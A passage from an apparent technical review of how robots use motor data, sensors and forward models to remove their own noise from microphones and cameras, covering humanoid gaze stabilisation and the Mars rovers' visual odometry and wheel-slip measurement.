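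Two later systems avoid motor data because of timing. In a quick movement, joint readings that arrive even 50 milliseconds late describe the wrong part of the movement. *Partially Adaptive Multichannel Joint Reduction of Ego-noise and Environmental Noise*, by Fang, Wittmer and colleagues at the University of Hamburg, states that synchronised motor data "may not be readily available". In the factorisation, their program learns W for the robot's noise in advance, so during use it fits only H for that noise, but both W and H for noise from the surroundings. It models the voice with a neural network trained on clean speech.

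They tested this with a small NAO humanoid that moved its right arm while crouching, at speeds that differed from those in the training recordings. They compared it with a method that kept the whole noise dictionary fixed and one that learned everything from the noisy recording. The method that learned everything performed worst when the only noise came from the robot, and the partly fixed method performed best when the team added noise from the surroundings. Prior knowledge of the robot's own noise evidently helps, but it can come from earlier recordings, without data on what the joints are doing.

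Lagacé, Ferland and Grondin (2023), in *Ego-noise reduction of a mobile robot using noise spatial covariance matrix learning*, raise the same objection about synchronisation. They mounted 16 microphones on a small wheeled robot and recorded 90 seconds of its noise. Their program cuts this recording into half-second segments and calculates how the signals at each pair of microphones are related in each frequency band, which depends largely on where the noise comes from. Later, it analyses each new half-second in the same way and finds the most similar stored segment. It compares sounds, whereas ASIMO's program compared joint states. Their program then combines the 16 signals so that noise with the stored pattern largely cancels out.

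In three rooms, this improved the average signal-to-noise ratio by 10 to 11 decibels. The speech recogniser's word error rate fell from 63% to 31% in a small office, from 90% to 36% in a large room and from 62% to 25% in a hallway. For speech without robot noise, the error rate was between 9% and 15%. The researchers compared their method only with unfiltered sound. They recorded the noise and the speech separately and mixed them afterwards, as the ASIMO team had done.

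### A walking robot that has to hear everything

Most of this work treats speech as the only sound worth keeping. A robot on security patrol also has to hear breaking glass, sirens and sounds that nobody listed in advance. In *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition*, published in September 2026, Koki Shoda and colleagues at the University of Tokyo address this problem for walking robots. *Open-set* means the program has to remove the robot's noise but preserve any other sound.

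Footsteps are harder to remove than motor noise. A steady motor concentrates much of its sound in a few frequency bands, leaving the others usable, whereas the sound of a footstep covers many bands and changes with the floor. Of the two robots in the study, the two-legged Unitree G1 took about two steps per second, and because it has ankles, each step made two impacts in quick succession. Its cooling fan added a steady noise between 3 and 5 kilohertz. The four-legged Unitree Go1 made about seven impacts per second, and its motors added noise between 1 and 3 kilohertz.

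Training a neural network for this task requires examples of mixed sound paired with the correct output. Engineers would normally record the robot walking in a quiet place, then repeat this for other robots, gaits and floors. Shoda and colleagues want the robot to learn from a recording of a single walk along its route in ordinary surroundings. They call this *annotation-free* because nobody has to record the noise separately or mark which parts of the recording contain only the robot.

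A program called RecurGraph finds those parts. It relies on the fact that the robot's noise recurs throughout the walk, while other sounds come and go:

1. It cuts the recording into five-second clips. A neural network that other researchers trained on sound and text converts each clip into a list of numbers, such that similar sounds get similar lists.
2. It averages all the lists. Since the robot's noise is in every clip, the average should mostly reflect that noise.
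3. It labels the tenth of the clips closest to the average as robot noise and the tenth furthest away as containing other sounds.
4. It links each clip to its 64 nearest neighbours and spreads the labels along these links. A clip with an uncertain score gets a higher one if its neighbours are robot noise.
5. It keeps the clips that score above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The training program mixes these clips with sounds from FSD50K, a public collection that covers 200 types of sound. The training target is the FSD50K sound alone. The program varies the relative loudness of the two sounds, sometimes adds echoes, and changes the speed of the robot noise by up to 2.5% to imitate small changes in gait.

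The network, Transfer-DiT, is adapted from SAM-Audio, a general program that extracts or removes sounds according to a written description. Since the task is always the same, the researchers removed the parts that process text. They left the original network's settings unchanged and trained only small additional layers. Guided by the microphone signal, the network transforms random numbers in 16 steps into a compressed version of the outside sound, which a decoder turns back into audio. It does not predict the robot's noise separately and subtract it, so there is no explicit prediction for a comparator to check, although the difference between the network's input and output would give an indirect one.

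Adapting a trained network worked much better than training the same design from scratch. When the noise and the outside sounds were equally strong, a classifier using the adapted network correctly identified 73% of the sounds on the two-legged robot and 70% on the four-legged one. With the network trained from scratch, it identified 52% and 43%.

For the main test, the researchers recorded walking noise at four places in and around one building. They used a plaza and an atrium for training, and a lobby and a corridor for testing, so the test floors and echoes were new. The training recording for each robot had 256 clips, about 21 minutes in total. Half the clips contained only robot noise, and the researchers added sounds to the other half by computer, so the recording simulated one from an ordinary patrol.

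The classifier then had to assign 256 test sounds per robot to 52 types. This table gives the percentage it identified correctly at three signal-to-noise ratios:

| Method | G1, −10 dB | G1, 0 dB | G1, 10 dB | Go1, −10 dB | Go1, 0 dB | Go1, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23 | 56 | 79 | 11 | 48 | 70 |
| Semi-blind infinite NMF | 14 | 48 | 71 | 13 | 46 | 74 |
| Harmonic NMF | 14 | 46 | 62 | 11 | 34 | 55 |
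| SAM-Audio with a written description | 23 | 47 | 37 | 18 | 39 | 44 |
| Conformer (neural network) | 25 | 71 | 86 | 17 | 59 | 82 |
| Transfer-DiT | 43 | 76 | 86 | 34 | 71 | 86 |

Transfer-DiT outperforms the other methods most clearly when the robot's noise is strongest. The semi-blind method that did well on Hearbo's arm made recognition worse on the two-legged robot at every noise level. Shoda and colleagues argue that a sum of a few spectra cannot reproduce complicated sounds that overlap with footsteps. SAM-Audio also did poorly without adaptation, even though the researchers had chosen its instructions from over 100 candidates, because "mechanical footsteps" is too general a description of one robot's noise.

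When the classifier only had to separate alarming sounds from normal ones, the results for the two-legged robot were less consistent. At −5 decibels, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 on the unfiltered sound and 0.73 after Transfer-DiT. Sounds such as screams and gunshots stand out even through footsteps, so filtering helps less. On the four-legged robot, Transfer-DiT helped at every noise level.

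The researchers also played sounds through a loudspeaker while the four-legged robot walked nearby, so that noise and sound mixed in the air. The classifier identified 6 of 14 clips correctly without a filter, 9 with unadapted SAM-Audio and 10 with Transfer-DiT. A difference of one clip is too small to show which of the two is better under real conditions. The classifier identified 8 clips with Conformer, the strongest rival in the computer-mixed test, and only 2 with another network trained on the same clips.

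None of the methods in this study used motor commands or joint data. Harmonic NMF came from earlier work that used motor data to predict the pitch of the noise, but here the researchers gave it the correct pitch, measured from the isolated robot noise. Its poor results therefore do not show that joint data are useless to a walking robot. Knowing when each foot is about to land might well help a filter, but the study did not test this.

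### Drones and rotor speed

The best recent evidence in favour of motor data comes from drones. A propeller makes a tone at the frequency with which its blades pass, and further tones at multiples of that frequency. A two-bladed propeller that turns 100 times per second produces tones at 200, 400 and 600 hertz, so a filter can use the rotor speed to locate the noise directly.

Fontana, Drioli and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing drone audition with rotor-conditioned deep models*, added rotor speed as an input to three neural networks for recovering speech. They tested the networks at signal-to-noise ratios from −30 decibels, where the noise has a thousand times the power of the speech, to 0 decibels. All three improved, with statistically significant gains on measures of noise, distortion, intelligibility and speech quality. A small network with rotor speed came first or close to first with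 a quarter of the parameters. A simple measurement can evidently supply some of the information that a large network would otherwise have to infer from the sound.

Conditions in the field may be harsher than in this test. *DroneAudioset* (2025) is a collection of recordings for search and rescue, made with various drones, microphones and throttle settings. Its signal-to-noise ratios range from −2.5 down to −57.2 decibels. At the lowest ratio, the drone's noise has about 500,000 times the power of the sound that rescuers want to hear.

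### How much motor data help

A fair test of motor data adds them to a method and changes nothing else. In *Augmenting Bottleneck Features of Deep Neural Network Employing Motor State*, Lee and Chang ran such a test on Jibo, a small home robot with a turning head. They gave a speech recogniser one extra piece of information, whether the robot was moving or only running its fan. The share of speech sounds it got wrong fell from 28.8% to 28.2% during movement, and from 28.8% to 28.0% with only the fan running. A second network, which processed the motor state together with the sound, reduced the errors during movement to 25.8%. However, Lee and Chang did not test that network without the motor state, so the improvement may come mostly from the network itself.

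| Source | Motor information added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Ego-Noise Reduction Using a Motor Data-Guided Multichannel Dictionary* | Joint state, to select dictionary entries | A third less computation at equal or better noise reduction; significantly better with a moving head |
| Lee and Chang | Whether the robot is moving | Errors during movement fell from 28.8% to 28.2% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Similarity of joint states, to constrain activations | Better noise suppression over many movements |
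| Fontana and colleagues | Rotor speed | Significant gains for three networks at −30 to 0 dB |

Motor data helped in all four cases, though only slightly when the data showed just whether the robot was moving. Sound-only methods did better in tests by Tezuka and colleagues and by Nakadai and colleagues, but those tests compared them with an older way of using joint data.

The tests don't show which method is best overall, because they used different robots, sounds and measures. For a walking robot that has to recognise many kinds of sound, Transfer-DiT has the best results, and it uses only one microphone. For speech recorded on a drone in flight, networks that use rotor speed did best in the comparison by Fontana and colleagues. In both studies, the researchers trained neural networks on the noise of particular machines.

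Motor data are therefore useful but not necessary for good noise reduction. This limits what we can infer from a robot's hearing about its sense of agency. Transfer-DiT could process the same recording on a desktop computer with no body. In the loudspeaker test, a person steered the robot with a joystick, and the filter had no information about the joystick commands or the resulting leg movements.

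RecurGraph learns to recognise the robot's noise because it recurs, but recurrence is an imperfect sign that the robot caused a sound. The program became worse at telling robot noise from outside sound when only a quarter of the clips contained robot noise alone and one type of outside sound kept returning. It could learn to remove the hum of a ventilation system that runs along the whole patrol route. If a second G1 walked beside the first, a filter trained this way would probably remove both robots' footsteps, since nothing in its input indicates which robot made them.

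The methods with motor data could do somewhat better here, because they could detect that the second robot's steps do not match the first robot's joint movements. But joint states and rotor speeds describe movement, whatever caused it, and the joints also move when somebody pushes the robot. Jibo's on/off signal comes closest to a record of the movements the robot itself starts, but it does not distinguish one movement from another.

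## The iCub humanoid: steadying the view from motor commands and a gyroscope

A robot can compensate for its own motion before the camera captures an image, whereas a microphone filter cleans up sound that has already reached the robot. If the robot's body turns left, it can turn its eyes right at the same speed, so the image hardly moves. Engineers call this *gaze stabilisation*. It also prevents motion blur, which is hard to remove afterwards because the camera has smeared each moving point across several pixels.

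Engineers at the Italian Institute of Technology tried two ways of calculating the correction on the iCub, a child-sized research humanoid. One version of their program used the commands sent to the robot's motors, and the other used a gyroscope in its head.

### How camera movement becomes image movement

When a camera rotates, all points near the centre of the image move at about the same speed, however far away they are:

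image speed ≈ f × ω

Here ω is the camera's turning speed in radians per second, and f is the focal length in pixels, a measure of how strongly the lens magnifies. If f is 500 pixels and the camera turns at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second, the image moves at 250 pixels per second. At 50 images per second, it shifts 5 pixels between images. If each exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, every point also smears over 2.5 pixels.

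Habra, Grotz and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Gaze Stabilization of a Humanoid Robot based on Reafferences*, add the effect of sideways travel for a point at the centre of the image:

image speed = (f / Z) × v + f × ω

Here v is the camera's sideways speed and Z is the distance to the point. If the same camera moves sideways at 0.2 metres per second without turning, an object 1 metre away crosses the image at 100 pixels per second and an object 5 metres away at 20.

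Turning the eyes shifts near and far points in the image equally, so it can cancel sideways travel for only one distance at a time, and a stabilising program has to select that distance. To keep the object at 1 metre still, the eyes must turn fast enough to shift the image 100 pixels per second in the opposite direction. The object at 5 metres then moves in that direction at 80 pixels per second.

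Rotation moves points faster the farther they are from the centre of the image. On the horizontal midline, the speed during a sideways turn is f × ω × [1 + (x/f)²], where f is the focal length in pixels, ω is the camera's angular speed and x is the distance from the centre in pixels. In *iKinGazeCtrl*, Pattacini and Roncone (2010) give example settings for the iCub's gaze software in which the cameras have focal lengths of about 220 pixels. In an image 320 pixels wide, points at the left and right edges would then move about 50% faster than those in the middle.

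### Two ways to calculate the iCub's correction

Roncone, Pattacini and colleagues (2014), in *Gaze Stabilization for Humanoid Robots*, chose to steady the *fixation point*, where the two cameras' lines of sight meet. Small misalignments can make the lines miss each other, so the program uses the midpoint of the shortest segment between them.

The iCub has three joints in its torso, three in its neck and three for its eyes. The command-based version calculates how the fixation point will move from the speeds that the controller orders at these joints:

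(v, ω) = J · (q̇ torso, q̇ neck, q̇ eyes)

On the left, v is the velocity of the fixation point through space and ω is its rotational velocity, each made up of three numbers. On the right, each q̇ is a list of three joint speeds. J, the *Jacobian*, is a table with six rows and nine columns that converts joint speeds into movement of the fixation point. The program calculates its entries from the lengths and angles of the robot's body parts, so they change with the robot's posture.

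If a single joint turns the torso about a vertical axis and the fixation point is 1 metre in front of that axis, each radian per second at the joint moves the fixation point sideways at 1 metre per second. The relevant entry of J is therefore 1. When the joint turns at 20 degrees (0.35 radians) per second, the fixation point moves at 0.35 metres per second.

The gyroscope-based version starts from the measured rotation of the head:

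v = ω(gyro) × r

ω = ω(gyro)

Here ω(gyro) is the gyroscope reading, r is the line from the gyroscope to the fixation point, and × is the vector cross product, which gives the speed of a point at the end of a turning arm. A gyroscope measures rotation but not change in position, so if the torso leans and carries the head sideways, this version of the program can correct for the head's tilt but not for its sideways movement.

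Both versions end with the same step, which drives the head against the calculated movement:

q̇ neck = −J(neck)⁺ · ω

q̇ eyes = −J(eyes)⁺ · v

The symbol ⁺ marks a *pseudo-inverse*, which gives the joint speeds that produce a desired movement or come closest to it. The minus signs reverse the direction. The neck handles rotation, and the eyes handle the remaining movement of the fixation point. Roncone and colleagues divided the work this way because the eyes are faster than the neck but cannot rotate about the line of sight (roll).

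### What the iCub tests found

In the first experiment, the torso turned, bent forwards and tilted sideways at a commanded 20 degrees per second, first one joint at a time, then all three together. Without compensation, a turn at this speed would move the centre of the image at about 77 pixels per second. The team ran this sequence with no compensation, with command-based compensation and with gyroscope-based compensation. They measured success by the average optical flow across the image, excluding a 20-pixel border. Neither method used optical flow to steady the cameras, so the measure was an independent check.

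Compensation reduced the optical flow by 68.1% on average. The command-based version did 23.1% better than the gyroscope-based one, but Roncone and colleagues do not give the reduction for each version. If the command-based version left 23.1% less flow than the gyroscope-based one, the two left roughly 28% and 36% of the original flow, respectively. If their reductions differed by 23.1 percentage points, they left about 20% and 43%.

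Roncone and colleagues attribute the advantage to anticipation, but the command-based version also accounts for the head's change in position, which the gyroscope cannot measure. The experiment does not show how much of the 23.1% comes from better timing and how much from more complete information.

Using the neck as well as the eyes improved the results by 24.4%. The difference was greatest when the torso tilted far to one side. In those cases, both versions produced more image motion with the eyes alone than with no compensation at all, because the eyes cannot roll to correct for the tilt, even when the prediction is accurate.

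In the second experiment, the team switched off the torso motors and an experimenter shook the torso by hand. With no motor commands to work from, the robot could use only the gyroscope to steady its view. This reduced the optical flow by 78% on average, and using all six head joints was 21.4% better than using the eyes alone. This higher average reduction does not mean that the gyroscope handles outside disturbances better than the robot's own movements, because the experimenter could not repeat the shaking exactly and the team treated the test as qualitative.

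The 2014 program used either the commands or the gyroscope, not both at once, and the robot did not walk. Roncone, Pattacini and colleagues then built a complete controller that follows objects, makes *saccades* (quick jumps of the eyes to a new target) and steadies the view (*A Cartesian 6-DoF Gaze Controller for Humanoid Robots*, 2016). The released software uses the gyroscope for stabilisation by default. Pattacini and Roncone explain that if the user also switches on tracking, the head keeps correcting for torso movements after it has reached its target.

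### The cost of delay

A correction of exactly the right size still leaves image motion if it arrives late. Suppose the head swings back and forth as sin(2πft), where f is now the number of swings per second and t is time. The eyes make the same movement in reverse, but with a delay of d seconds. The error is

sin(2πft) − sin(2πf(t − d)) = 2 sin(πfd) × cos(2πft − πfd)

The cosine only describes the rhythm of the error. Its size, as a fraction of the original movement, is 2 sin(πfd):

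| Swings per second | 10 ms late | 50 ms late | 100 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 16% | 31% |
| 1 | 6% | 31% | 62% |
| 2 | 13% | 62% | 118% |

When the delay reaches a sixth of a swing, the fraction reaches 100% and the correction no longer helps. With a longer delay, the correction makes the image less steady. At two swings per second, a sixth of a swing is 83 milliseconds.

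A program calculates optical flow from two images, which a camera running at 30 images per second takes 33 milliseconds apart, and processing adds to that delay. A gyroscope is much faster, but it can only detect a movement that has already begun. With motor commands, the program can command the torso to move and the head to move the opposite way at the same moment. If the motors respond equally slowly, their delays cancel out.

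If the torso jams, however, the head still turns, and the correction itself makes the image slide.

Roncone and colleagues mention another solution for regular movements, a controller by Gay, Ijspeert and Santos-Victor that matches an oscillator to the rhythm of the optical flow while a robot walks. As long as the gait stays regular, the controller can then predict the next swing without using the commands to the legs.

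### Robots with human gaze reflexes

Many engineers have instead copied the reflexes that steady human vision. The *vestibulo-ocular reflex* (VOR) turns the eyes against a rotation of the head, which the balance organs of the inner ear detect. *Exploring vestibulo-ocular adaptation in a closed-loop neuro-robotic experiment using STDP* (2020) notes that the reflex works in darkness because it does not depend on vision. According to *VOR Adaptation on a Humanoid iCub Robot Using a Spiking Cerebellar Model* (2020), its *gain* (eye speed divided by head speed) is close to 1 for head rotations below 5 hertz, so the eyes nearly cancel the movement. In a robot, a gyroscope replaces the inner ear. The second version of the iCub's stabilization method is essentially a VOR that also uses the neck.

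The *optokinetic reflex* (OKR) turns the eyes in the direction the image slides. It is slower than the VOR but can correct whatever the VOR has missed. *Motion Control on Bionic Eyes* (2019) describes how Shibata and Schaal combined the two reflexes with a learning controller in 2001. A third reflex, the *vestibulocollic reflex*, uses the neck muscles to keep the head steady.

Vannucci, Falotico and colleagues (2017), in *A comprehensive gaze stabilization controller based on cerebellar internal models*, implemented all three reflexes on an iCub head. Each reflex has a simple controller and a learned model that adds a further command. The learned model is inspired by the cerebellum, the part of the brain that adjusts these reflexes in animals. The simple controllers for the eyes and neck use the head's orientation and turning speed, and the one for the OKR uses the position and speed of a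 visual target.

The main part of the model divides the possible states of the robot into overlapping regions, each with its own linear rule for calculating a command. For a current state x, it blends the rules:

y(x) = Σ p(k) y(k) / Σ p(k)

Here y(k) is the command from the rule for region k, and p(k) is a weight that increases as x gets closer to the centre of that region. This program averages over several regions, whereas ASIMO's used only the nearest stored example.

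The program uses the simple controller's output as an error signal, so the model keeps adjusting as long as that controller is making corrections. In a test at one swing per second, the model gradually took over the correcting, and the simple controller's output fell towards zero.

The team mounted the head on a platform that rocked it up and down, and measured how fast a fixed target moved in the camera image during the last 5 seconds of each 14-second trial. They aimed for less than 4 degrees per second, the level at which human vision counts as stable. The optokinetic reflex was off because the target did not move. The head's joint sensors did not report speeds, so the program had to calculate them from successive positions, which added a delay of about 100 milliseconds. The team then delayed the other signals to match. The last column of this table applies the delay formula to show what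 a perfect but late correction would have left:

| Swings per second | Platform speed (deg/s) | Image speed (deg/s) | Share left | Share left by a 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 18.6 | 1.0 | 5% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 9% | 62% |
| 1.2 | 29.6 | 7.9 | 27% | 74% |
| 1.4 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 27% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 39.7 | 27.2 | 68% | 91% |

The learned models evidently compensated for much of the delay. In a regular swing, the head's current angle and speed determine where it will be a tenth of a second later, so a model can learn to send its correction early. An unexpected push has no such pattern for the model to learn.

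The neck and eye reflexes together steadied the image better than either did alone. At one swing per second, the image moved at 2.2 degrees per second with both reflexes, 4.0 with only the neck reflex and 7.9 with only the eye reflex. When the target itself moved up and down, the team switched on the optokinetic reflex, and the image moved at 3.7 degrees per second.

For the walking test, Vannucci and colleagues used SABIAN, a humanoid with an iCub head on a human-sized body. It took eight steps of 16 centimetres, one per second. The walk was too short for the models to learn anything useful, so the team trained them beforehand on recordings of four walks. In a new walk, stabilisation reduced the vertical image speed from 6.6 to 3.2 degrees per second. When the robot's torso balance control was switched off, the head shook more, and stabilisation reduced the speed from 8.2 to 3.3. These figures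 exclude sideways image motion, which the team could not correct because the inertial sensor's estimate of the head's heading drifted.

Like the iCub's gyroscope version, the controller does not correct for movement of the head through space. In one simulation, the torso swung about three axes at one swing per second. The head's orientation stayed nearly constant, but the image still moved sideways at 8.1 degrees per second because the torso carried the head with it. Walking causes similar errors. If a head bobs 2 centimetres above and below its average height twice per second, an object 1 metre away appears to move at up to 14 degrees per second, and one 5 metres away at up to 3, even if the head never tilts.

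### Subtracting the predicted movement from the reflexes

A robot that has both a command-based correction and reflexes can correct the same movement twice. Suppose the body turns right at 20 degrees per second and only the eyes compensate. The command-based correction follows the body's joints and correctly turns the eyes left at 20 degrees per second. But the gyroscope also registers the turn, so the vestibulo-ocular reflex (VOR) adds another 20 degrees per second to the left. The eyes turn twice as fast as they should, and the image slides right instead of staying still.

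Averaging the commands avoids this but fails when somebody pushes the robot. The joints do not move, so the joint-based program outputs a correction of zero, which makes the averaged correction too small. Reflexes also interfere with deliberate eye movements. When the robot looks to the right, the optokinetic reflex (OKR) turns its eyes back towards the left. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied the same problem in the fly.

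Habra and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Catholic University of Louvain, used the fly's supposed solution on the humanoid ARMAR-III. Their forward model predicts the gyroscope reading and the optical flow that the robot's own joint movements should cause. The reflexes receive only the residuals:

VOR input = gyroscope reading − predicted reading

OKR input = measured optical flow − predicted optical flow

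In the example, the forward model predicts a reading of 20 degrees per second, so the residual is zero and the VOR does nothing. If somebody pushes the robot so that it turns at the same speed, the prediction is zero and the VOR receives the full 20. If the model predicts only 18 during a deliberate turn, the VOR corrects the remaining 2. To predict optical flow, the model also needs the distance to the target whenever the camera changes position as well as turning.

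The team's diagram shows an efference copy entering the forward model, but they used joint speeds from the encoders instead. The encoders have almost no delay, and using them lets engineers control the body by force instead of speed. With encoder readings as the input, a joint turned by hand would count as the robot's own movement, as with ASIMO's templates.

They tested the system with three disturbances:

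- The robot turned its hip to and fro, at up to about 20 degrees per second.
- Its wheeled base turned in the same way, but the gaze program received no information about this. It stood in for a push from outside.
- The robot stayed still while a chessboard pattern moved on a television screen.

The joint-based program worked best for the hip movement, and the VOR for the base movement. Only the OKR could follow the moving pattern. The combined system performed about as well as the best single method in each case, and better than adding or averaging the three. During the hip movement, the predictions matched the gyroscope and camera signals closely, so the reflexes received almost no input. Habra and colleagues present the scores as bar charts without printed values.

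These movements were slow, with the hip and base swinging once every 8 seconds. As the delay table shows, even a correction 100 milliseconds late would leave only 8% of such a movement uncorrected, so the test provides little evidence about speed. The joint-based program also had the advantage of moving both the neck and the eyes, while the reflexes moved only the eyes. The results do show that subtracting the prediction keeps the corrections from interfering with each other.

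### Newer robots

A more recent humanoid learned to hold a camera steady without an explicit model of its own movement. In *Hold My Beer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 in simulation by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. One neural network controls the arms 100 times per second, and another controls the legs and waist 50 times per second. Both receive joint positions and speeds, the body's turning speed, the direction of gravity and the robot's recent commands. The training rewards low hand acceleration, whether the hand holds a drink or a camera.

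This reduced the hand's acceleration by 50% to 80% compared with other controllers. With the manufacturer's controller, the hand accelerated at about 5 metres per second squared while the robot stepped on the spot, more than ten times the human level. The team also recorded video while the robot turned continuously and reported that the visible jitter disappeared. They did not measure image motion, which acceleration does not capture. A camera turning at a constant speed has no angular acceleration, but its image still slides at f × ω.

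Faster control did not help every part of the body. When the leg network also ran 100 times per second, the hand shook more after a sudden stop, and some trials failed. Li and colleagues suggest that the faster network was more sensitive to sensor noise and delays. The networks output target joint positions but do not predict the camera's movement, so the system has no prediction to compare with the movement that follows.

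Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Head Stabilization for Wheeled Bipedal Robots via Force-Estimation-Based Admittance Control*, describe a robot with two wheeled legs whose program estimates the force of the ground on them. The program then lets the legs give way to bumps so that the head moves up and down less. They tested this only in simulation.

Flapping wings shake a camera even more than legs do. *Artificial Microsaccade Compensation* (2025) directly reports image motion for a flapping-wing robot. In ten laboratory recordings, its method reduced the motion from 1.0–1.2 pixels to 0.1–0.2 pixels.

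Other recent work is about where a robot looks. *TAGA* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned to look at the terrain that matters for its next steps. In *DIJIT* (2025), Kamali Tabrizi, Chi and colleagues built a robot head whose eyes reach 85% of the peak speed of human saccades, with an average error of just over 1 degree. An optokinetic reflex added to such a head would oppose every saccade unless the program either subtracted the expected image motion first, as on ARMAR-III, or switched the reflex off until the eyes stopped.

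## Rovers and a walking robot: reading the gap between expected and measured motion

The gaze controllers on the iCub and ARMAR-III treat image motion as an error and try to remove it, whereas NASA's Mars rovers use it to measure how far they have travelled. Wheel encoders can't reliably provide this distance because they cannot detect that the wheels are spinning in place. The gap between the expected distance and the distance measured from the camera images shows how badly the wheels are slipping.

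Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, were the first rovers to use visual odometry on another planet. Their drivers on Earth usually sent commands only once per *sol*, or Martian day, so each rover had to keep track of its own position during a drive. The design allowed an error of 10% over 100 metres. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the wheel encoders and an inertial sensor comfortably kept the error within this limit on easy ground, but not on steep slopes or sand.

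### How two pairs of images reveal a movement

Each rover has two navigation cameras side by side on a mast. It takes a pair of images, drives up to 75 centimetres, and takes another pair. A program then calculates the movement in five steps:

1. It selects points that are easy to recognise, mainly corners with strong contrast, and spreads the selection across the image.
2. It finds each point in both images of the first pair and draws a line from each camera towards it. The point's 3D position is where the lines meet. If they miss each other by too much, the program discards the point.
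3. It finds the same points in the second pair of images and calculates their new 3D positions.
4. It checks that the distances between the points have stayed the same. The ground is rigid, so a point that seems to have moved relative to the others is probably a false match.
5. It calculates which movement of the rover would best explain the remaining changes.

Suppose three stones lie at (−1, 4), (2, 5) and (0, 6), where the first number is metres to the right of the camera and the second is metres ahead. After the drive they are at (−1, 3.55), (2, 4.55) and (0, 5.55). The distances between them are unchanged and each is 0.45 metres less far ahead, so the rover has moved forward 0.45 metres. A fourth point seems to have moved from (1, 5) to (1.3, 4.9). Its distance from the first stone has grown from 2.24 to 2.67 metres, so the program discards it.

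Real measurements never agree this well. The program models each point as

P(after) = R × P(before) + T + e

Here R and T are the rotation and shift of the scene as seen from the rover, which are the reverse of the rover's own movement, and e is the error for that point. To remove any remaining false matches, the program picks a few points at random, for instance six, and calculates the movement that fits them. It then counts how many of the other points this movement would put within about half a pixel of where they actually appear. It repeats this many times and keeps the points that agree with the most successful guess. Finally, it uses these points to find the R and T that minimise

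sum over all points of eᵀ × W × e

W is a table of weights, different for each point, that gives precisely located points more influence.

### What the wheels and the inertial sensor contribute

The program needs a first guess of the movement because the rover takes images so rarely that a stone's position in the image can change a lot from one pair to the next. The inertial sensor measures how the rover has turned and tilted, and the encoders measure how far the wheels have rolled. The program uses these measurements to predict where each point should appear in the second pair of images, and starts searching there.

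If the wheels in the example rolled 0.60 metres, the program predicts that the first stone will be 3.40 metres ahead, but the images show it at 3.55 metres. The program therefore shortens its estimate of the drive by 15 centimetres, to 0.45 metres. A moderately wrong first guess makes the search harder but does not distort the final estimate. If the program finds too few points or its calculation fails, the rover keeps the first guess.

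In the first two years, the images normally corrected only the rover's position. The inertial sensor usually drifted by less than 3 degrees per hour, so its estimate of the rover's orientation was already good enough.

*Visual-inertial odometry* combines the two sources more closely by finding a single estimate of position, orientation and speed that fits both the image points and the inertial readings. The inertial readings cover the short intervals between images, and the images correct the accumulated drift in the inertial estimate. The standard method uses no motor commands, so it also works for a handheld camera.

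The rovers' first guess comes from encoders, which measure what the wheels did, so it does not use motor commands directly either. The command matters when the rover calculates slip.

### Slip as a comparison with the command

Wheel slip is the share of the commanded distance that the rover failed to cover:

slip = 1 − measured distance / commanded distance

If a rover is commanded to drive 0.60 metres and moves 0.45 metres, as measured from its images, the slip is 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 25%. A slip of 100% means the rover is stuck, and anything higher means it is moving backwards. Maimone and colleagues report a slip of 125% when Spirit tried to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees, so it slid back 25 centimetres for every metre it was supposed to climb.

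This calculation contains a very simple forward model, which predicts that the rover will travel as far as it is commanded to. The engineers also had a better model, made by driving a test rover on sand on Earth and tabulating the slip to expect on different slopes. These tables predicted Opportunity's slip well on pure sand, but not on bedrock or on mixtures of rock and sand. The human drivers used them to plan routes, while the rover measured its actual motion.

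The formula covers only progress along the path, but a rover that drives across a slope also slides sideways. On one 19-metre drive up and across a slope, a position estimate from Opportunity's wheels and inertial sensor alone would have been nearly 5 metres from the visual odometry estimate. The drivers therefore marked *keep-out zones* around rocks, and the program stopped the rover if its corrected position came too close to one. This halted several drives on the slope above Wopmay, a rock 1.5 metres long.

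Rovers on Mars usually had no independent record of their position, so the best tests of accuracy come from Earth. In one, a test rover drove 2.45 metres over rocks, with slip of up to 85%. The error in the estimate from the wheels and inertial sensor exceeded the permitted 10% after 1.4 metres. With visual odometry, the error stayed below 1% of the distance travelled.

### Opportunity in the sand

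Visual odometry was so slow on the rovers' 20-megahertz processors that the drivers often left it off. Each step took about three minutes, which limited a rover to roughly 10 metres per hour. On sol 446, Opportunity was driving without visual odometry across a sand ripple later named Purgatory. The wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres, but the tracks they left were only 2 metres long.

To free the rover, the drivers commanded 2 metres at a time and used visual odometry to measure how far it moved. From sol 463 to sol 483, slip was between 98.9% and 99.5%, so the rover advanced 5 to 11 millimetres for each metre commanded. The team checked some of these measurements against sharper images from another pair of cameras and found an average error of 2 millimetres or less per step.

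The rover was supposed to continue while it hardly moved, and to stop once it moved substantially or the calculation failed. On sol 484 the calculation failed three times because the rover had finally moved too far for the program to find the same points.

Afterwards the drivers introduced the *slip check*. Opportunity would drive 5 metres without visual odometry, then measure a single 20-centimetre step. If it had covered less than a minimum fraction of that step, it stopped for the day. Slip checks ended drives on sols 501 and 603, and the rover could continue one sol later each time, whereas escaping from Purgatory had taken 39 sols.

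### The rover's own shadow and tracks

The assumption that most of the scene is motionless failed on sol 235, when Opportunity's cameras pointed at two small rocks and a large shadow of the rover. The program found more usable points on the shadow than on the rocks. Because the shadow moved with the rover, the program underestimated how far the rover had moved and recorded a wrong position.

The rover causes the shadow in its images, much as a robot's motors cause noise in its microphone signal. A forward model could predict the shadow's outline from the rover's shape and the direction of the sun. Opportunity had no such model, so its human drivers had to account for the shadow when planning where to point the cameras.

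The rover also makes its own tracks, but they stay in place. In smooth sand they were often the only marks the program could follow, and Opportunity sometimes had to drive backwards to keep them in view. A feature's usefulness for visual odometry therefore depends on whether it moves with the rover, regardless of what caused it.

### Curiosity and Perseverance

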